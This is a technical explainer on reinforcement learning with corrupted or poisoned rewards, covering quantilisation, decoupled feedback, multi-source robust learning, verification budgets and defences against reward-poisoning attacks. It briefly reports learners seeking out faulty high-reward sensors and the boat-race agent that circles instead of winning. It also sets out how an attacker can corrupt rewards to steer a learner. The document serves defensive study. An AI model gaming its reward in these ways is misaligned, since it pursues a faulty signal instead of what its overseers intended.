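| Observed reward | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if the sensor works | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if the sensor reverses every reward | 0 | 1 |

A robot that spends n of 100 steps in the shower has a regret of 100 − n if the sensor works and n if the sensor reverses the rewards. As with World A and World B, no strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret than tossing a coin, which here gives 50.

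The worst case gets worse with more rooms. Suppose the robot can go to any of ten rooms at each step. Ten environments could all produce the same readings, each with a true reward of 1 in a different room and 0 everywhere else. Over 100 steps, the robot's true rewards across the ten environments add up to 100, so in at least one of them it earns 10 or less and has a regret of at least 90. Again, no strategy does better in the worst case than choosing at random.

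A method that learns from reversed rewards must therefore rely on an assumption that rules out the reversed environment. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) tests a learner whose feedback reverses the reward in about 30% of episodes, depending on the context. The learner's true reward rises to about 0.7 per episode, compared with 0.729 for the best policy. In this test, most actions usually earn no true reward, whereas in the reversed environment most would earn one. Assuming in advance that rewards are rare would be enough to tell the two environments apart.

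### When only a few states are corrupt

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to protect a learner that prefers one state over the others. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt and that the learner can reach every state and stay there. High rewards are also common in the easy environment they assume, where for any δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

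A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for every possible environment, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the true reward it expects. It treats a high reading only as evidence of the true reward, and would avoid a state whose reading it thought false. Still, with only two corrupt states among n, its worst-case regret can approach 1 − 1/n per step, as high as that of a learner that simply maximises the observed reward.

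With five rooms, two environments that fit the same readings are:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the learner settles on room 5, it loses 0.8 per step in the second environment. It might instead treat perfect scores as suspect and settle on room 4. But the readings also fit an environment in which the true reward is 0.2 in room 4 and 1 in room 1. With 100 rooms, the loss could be 0.99 per step.

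Revisiting a room doesn't help, because it always gives the same reading, so the learner's choice depends on its initial beliefs. If those beliefs are right about how corruption usually occurs, its average loss can still be small. But an attacker who knows which room the learner prefers can corrupt that one. Accidental errors can have the same effect, since a learner that looks for high readings will tend to find the faulty sensors that produce them.

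### Choosing at random among good states

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the learner choose at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose at most q of S states are corrupt and high rewards are as common as before. The list then has at least about (1 − δ)S states, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)S). Any other state on the list really pays at least δ. The average regret per step is therefore at most

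1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)S)).

A higher δ means better rewards but a shorter list, on which the corrupt states make up a larger share. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/S), which gives a bound of

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

With two corrupt states among 2,000, δ is about 0.97 and the list has at least about 63 states. The learner picks a corrupt state at most about 3% of the time, and its expected regret is at most 0.06 per step. If 4% of the states are corrupt, the regret bound rises to 0.36.

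Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
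| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilisation usually did much better, but its results varied widely between runs because each run ended on one randomly chosen tile. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, quantilisation earned far less than the 0.45 expected from choosing the goal tile or the corrupt tile with equal probability.

Ordinary exploration doesn't give the same protection. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the shower. A robot that uses quantilisation picks at random between the two rooms instead of between actions, so it picks the kitchen half the time.

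In most tasks, a learner can't earn much by staying in one place. A more general version of quantilisation therefore chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. Its guarantee is often weak, because the learner spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that quantilisation could still help in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that much could choose from many winning strategies.

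Quantilisation relies on good states being much more common than corrupt ones. In the example with 2,000 states, if an attacker could make 630 worthless states look excellent instead of two, the learner could choose a corrupt state about ten times in eleven.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner finds out about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the shower's false reading. With decoupled feedback, the learner can also receive reports about the rewards of other states. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

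Everitt and colleagues assume that false reports depend on where the learner receives them, as they would with a faulty sensor. In at most q states, the reports may be false. The learner may also know that certain states are safe, meaning that every report it receives there is true. It can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The learner can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
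- The learner can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q different states.

A report from a safe state is always true. If the learner has more than 2q reports from different states, at most q of them are false, so the true reports are in the majority and all agree. The learner only has to visit every state often enough to receive all the available reports.

Because it can reach every state from every other, even a random walk does this in a finite expected time. Everitt and colleagues give an upper bound of

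4D·A^(2D)·S³

steps, where A is the number of actions and D is the expected time needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. With ten states, four actions and D = 2, this is about two million steps, although a learner that planned its route could be much faster. Once it knows the true rewards, its average regret goes to zero. Under the same conditions, so does that of the Bayesian learner that failed without decoupled feedback.

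These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose at most one of the robot's two rooms is corrupt, and the reports in both rooms agree that the shower's reward is 0 and the kitchen's is 1. The reports must be right, even though there are only two for each room, because both rooms would have to be corrupt for them to be wrong. If the reports disagreed, the robot couldn't tell which to believe.

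Whether a real system meets the conditions depends on how it gets its feedback. People could evaluate a robot's behaviour once it is back in the laboratory, which may be a safe state. A system that learns values from stories could get information about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Inferring rewards from a person's actions is less reliable, because the actions a robot sees mostly give information about nearby states.

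Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that watches a person in room 2. The person appears to try to stay there, but ends up in room 1 half the time. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and often fail, with a faulty sensor making the robot misread the attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and room 1 provides no evidence about which is right. If the robot thinks the sensor is more likely to be working, it stays in room 2, which is the worst possible choice if the person wants to leave.

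Decoupled feedback also fails if the reports share an error that doesn't depend on where the learner is. If the person who evaluates the robot wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the reports from every room will all make the same mistake. A corrupted laboratory would be worse, because the robot would accept its reports without comparing them with any others.

### Several sources of data

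An honest majority of data sources can also expose a dishonest one. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives several datasets, fewer than half of them corrupt, where the honest ones all come from the same distribution. The learner's error goes to zero as each source supplies more data, unlike in Kearns and Li's setting with a single dataset.

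Suppose eleven companies each count the same number of clicks for the website, and one of them lies. The results for item A in World A and World B are:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ten honest companies report | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| The dishonest company reports | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all reports | About 6/11 | About 6/11 |
| Median of the companies' rates | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |

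The two worlds look the same if the site pools all the reports, but the site can easily tell the worlds apart if it keeps each company's results separate. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner can't generally get the benefit of separate sources by merging the datasets and applying a robust method to the result.

The dishonest company would have to report a rate close to the others' to avoid standing out. With 1,000 reports per company, chance typically moves an honest rate by about 0.016. A lie of that size shifts the average of the eleven rates by about 0.0015, whereas poisoning the pooled reports causes an unavoidable error of 0.05.

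Collecting more reports from each company reduces this error further, but adding more companies may not. If each company supplied only one report, knowing its source would not help the site judge whether it was honest, so the site would do no better than with pooled data.

*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to agents that explore copies of the same MDP and send their results to a server. The server calculates an average and a margin of error for each agent, finds the largest group of agents whose ranges all share at least one value, and averages that group's results. A dishonest agent could claim to have an enormous dataset, so the server limits how much weight the largest datasets receive. This unavoidably wastes some honest data, because there is no way to tell which large datasets are genuine.

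The method for estimating averages works as long as fewer than half the agents are dishonest. The guarantee for live reinforcement learning holds only if at most about a third are dishonest, and it covers only the honest agents' regret, since the server can't control what the others do.

All of this depends on the learner knowing which data come from independent sources. An attacker who registers twelve fake companies can outvote ten honest ones. If the honest companies all use the same faulty click counter, their agreement doesn't show that their counts are right.

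When honest data are in the minority, a learner can still narrow down the possible answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers methods that produce a short list of answers instead of one. A few verified data points can then show which answer to choose. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that this can take far fewer verified points than the data have dimensions. But earlier methods listed only rough answers, so the chosen answer was rough too.

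### Verifying a limited number of rewards

A learner that can check some rewards may need only a few checks. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit learner that can choose in each round whether to obtain the true reward, for example through an audit or a secure connection. The attacker can change all the other rewards, with no limit on the total change.

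The simplest strategy is to verify every reward while comparing the arms, then commit to the best arm and ignore all later rewards. Suppose the site knows that one item's click rate is 0.1 higher than the other's, but not which. With about 1,400 verified reports on each item, it will choose wrongly less than once in a million attempts. Showing the worse item during the comparison adds about 140 to the regret. In a run of a million rounds, the attacker can falsify the remaining 997,200 reports without changing the site's choice.

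If the gap Δ is unknown, the learner keeps verifying rewards until the difference between the arms is clear. Each inferior arm requires on the order of log T/Δ² verifications and adds regret of order log T/Δ, the same order as with uncorrupted data. Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can restore logarithmic regret if its number of verifications grows substantially more slowly than log T.

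A fixed budget of B verifications for K arms can't guarantee this. If the attacker can change every unverified reward, then for every learner there is an environment with regret of at least order

T√(K/B).

If a site verifies 100 reports on each of two items, its estimate of the difference between their click rates is typically off by about 0.07 by chance. If the true difference is 0.05, the site picks the worse item about 24% of the time and loses about 12,000 clicks on average over a million rounds. This loss, called regret, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of verified reports. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the combined total over T rounds is therefore at least of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

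Verification can also help against an attacker with a corruption budget C. Secure-BARBAR extends BARBAR, the algorithm that keeps retesting every arm. It uses the verified average for each arm to limit how far unverified rewards can move the estimate. Against a weak adversary, corruption then adds regret of order

K × min(C, T√(K/B)),

up to logarithmic factors. With two arms, a million rounds, 100,000 verifications and C = 100,000, this is about 9,000 instead of 200,000, before constants and logarithms. Rangi and colleagues also describe a version for strong adversaries, but the learner has to know C.

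These guarantees assume that every verified reward is true. If the attacker also controls one in eleven audits, it can apply the World A and World B construction to the audited rewards alone. The learner again cannot tell a click rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6, however many audits the site runs.

### Planning for every reward that fits the attack

Sometimes a learner has no trustworthy source to consult but knows something about how the attacker works. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the general problem, in which several reward functions are equally plausible given the feedback. The learner can look for a policy whose worst-case performance across those functions is as good as possible.

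Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to an attacker who makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target policy ahead of every other by a chosen margin. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the attacker wants action A to lead by 0.1 in a problem with one state:

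| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Observed reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the learner knows the margin, it can infer what the true rewards might be. An attacker that changes rewards no more than necessary would leave any rival it altered exactly 0.1 below A, so it could have altered B but not C. The true rewards are therefore 0.6 − x for A and 0.5 + x for B, for some unknown x of at least zero.

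If the learner chooses A more often than B, its true reward falls as x rises. If it chooses each action half the time, it earns 0.55 whatever x is, compared with 0.3 for always choosing A. No other policy guarantees a higher reward. This halves the loss relative to the best action, from 0.5 to 0.25. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no defence can in general reduce the loss from such attacks by much more than half.

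In an MDP, the learner can find the best defensive policy by linear programming, and that policy's true score is never lower than its observed score. In a test with four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target policy had −0.42 and the defensive policy had 0.03. However, the defensive policy can do worse than the target policy when actions strongly affect which states come next.

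The learner also needs a good upper limit on the attacker's margin. In the example, if it assumes the margin is at most 0.05, it treats A's lead of 0.1 as genuine and chooses A, so the defence has no effect. If the limit is too high, the learner may lose reward when there is no attack. For example, if the genuine rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, it would lose an average of 0.05 per step by choosing between A and B at random. An attacker who knows the learner's limit can use a margin just above it, although a larger margin requires a larger change to the rewards.

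Random errors in the observed rewards cause a further problem because they shift altered actions away from the exact margin. Accepting approximate matches helped in simulations by Banihashem and colleagues, but it can also make the learner suspect honest rewards.

An attacker that changes rewards more than it needs to can make the defence harm the learner. Suppose it leaves A at 0.3 and C at 0.1, and reports 0 for B. C now has the second-highest observed reward, so a learner that sets no limit on the margin suspects C and chooses between A and C at random. It earns 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 it would have earned by choosing A, as the attacker wanted.
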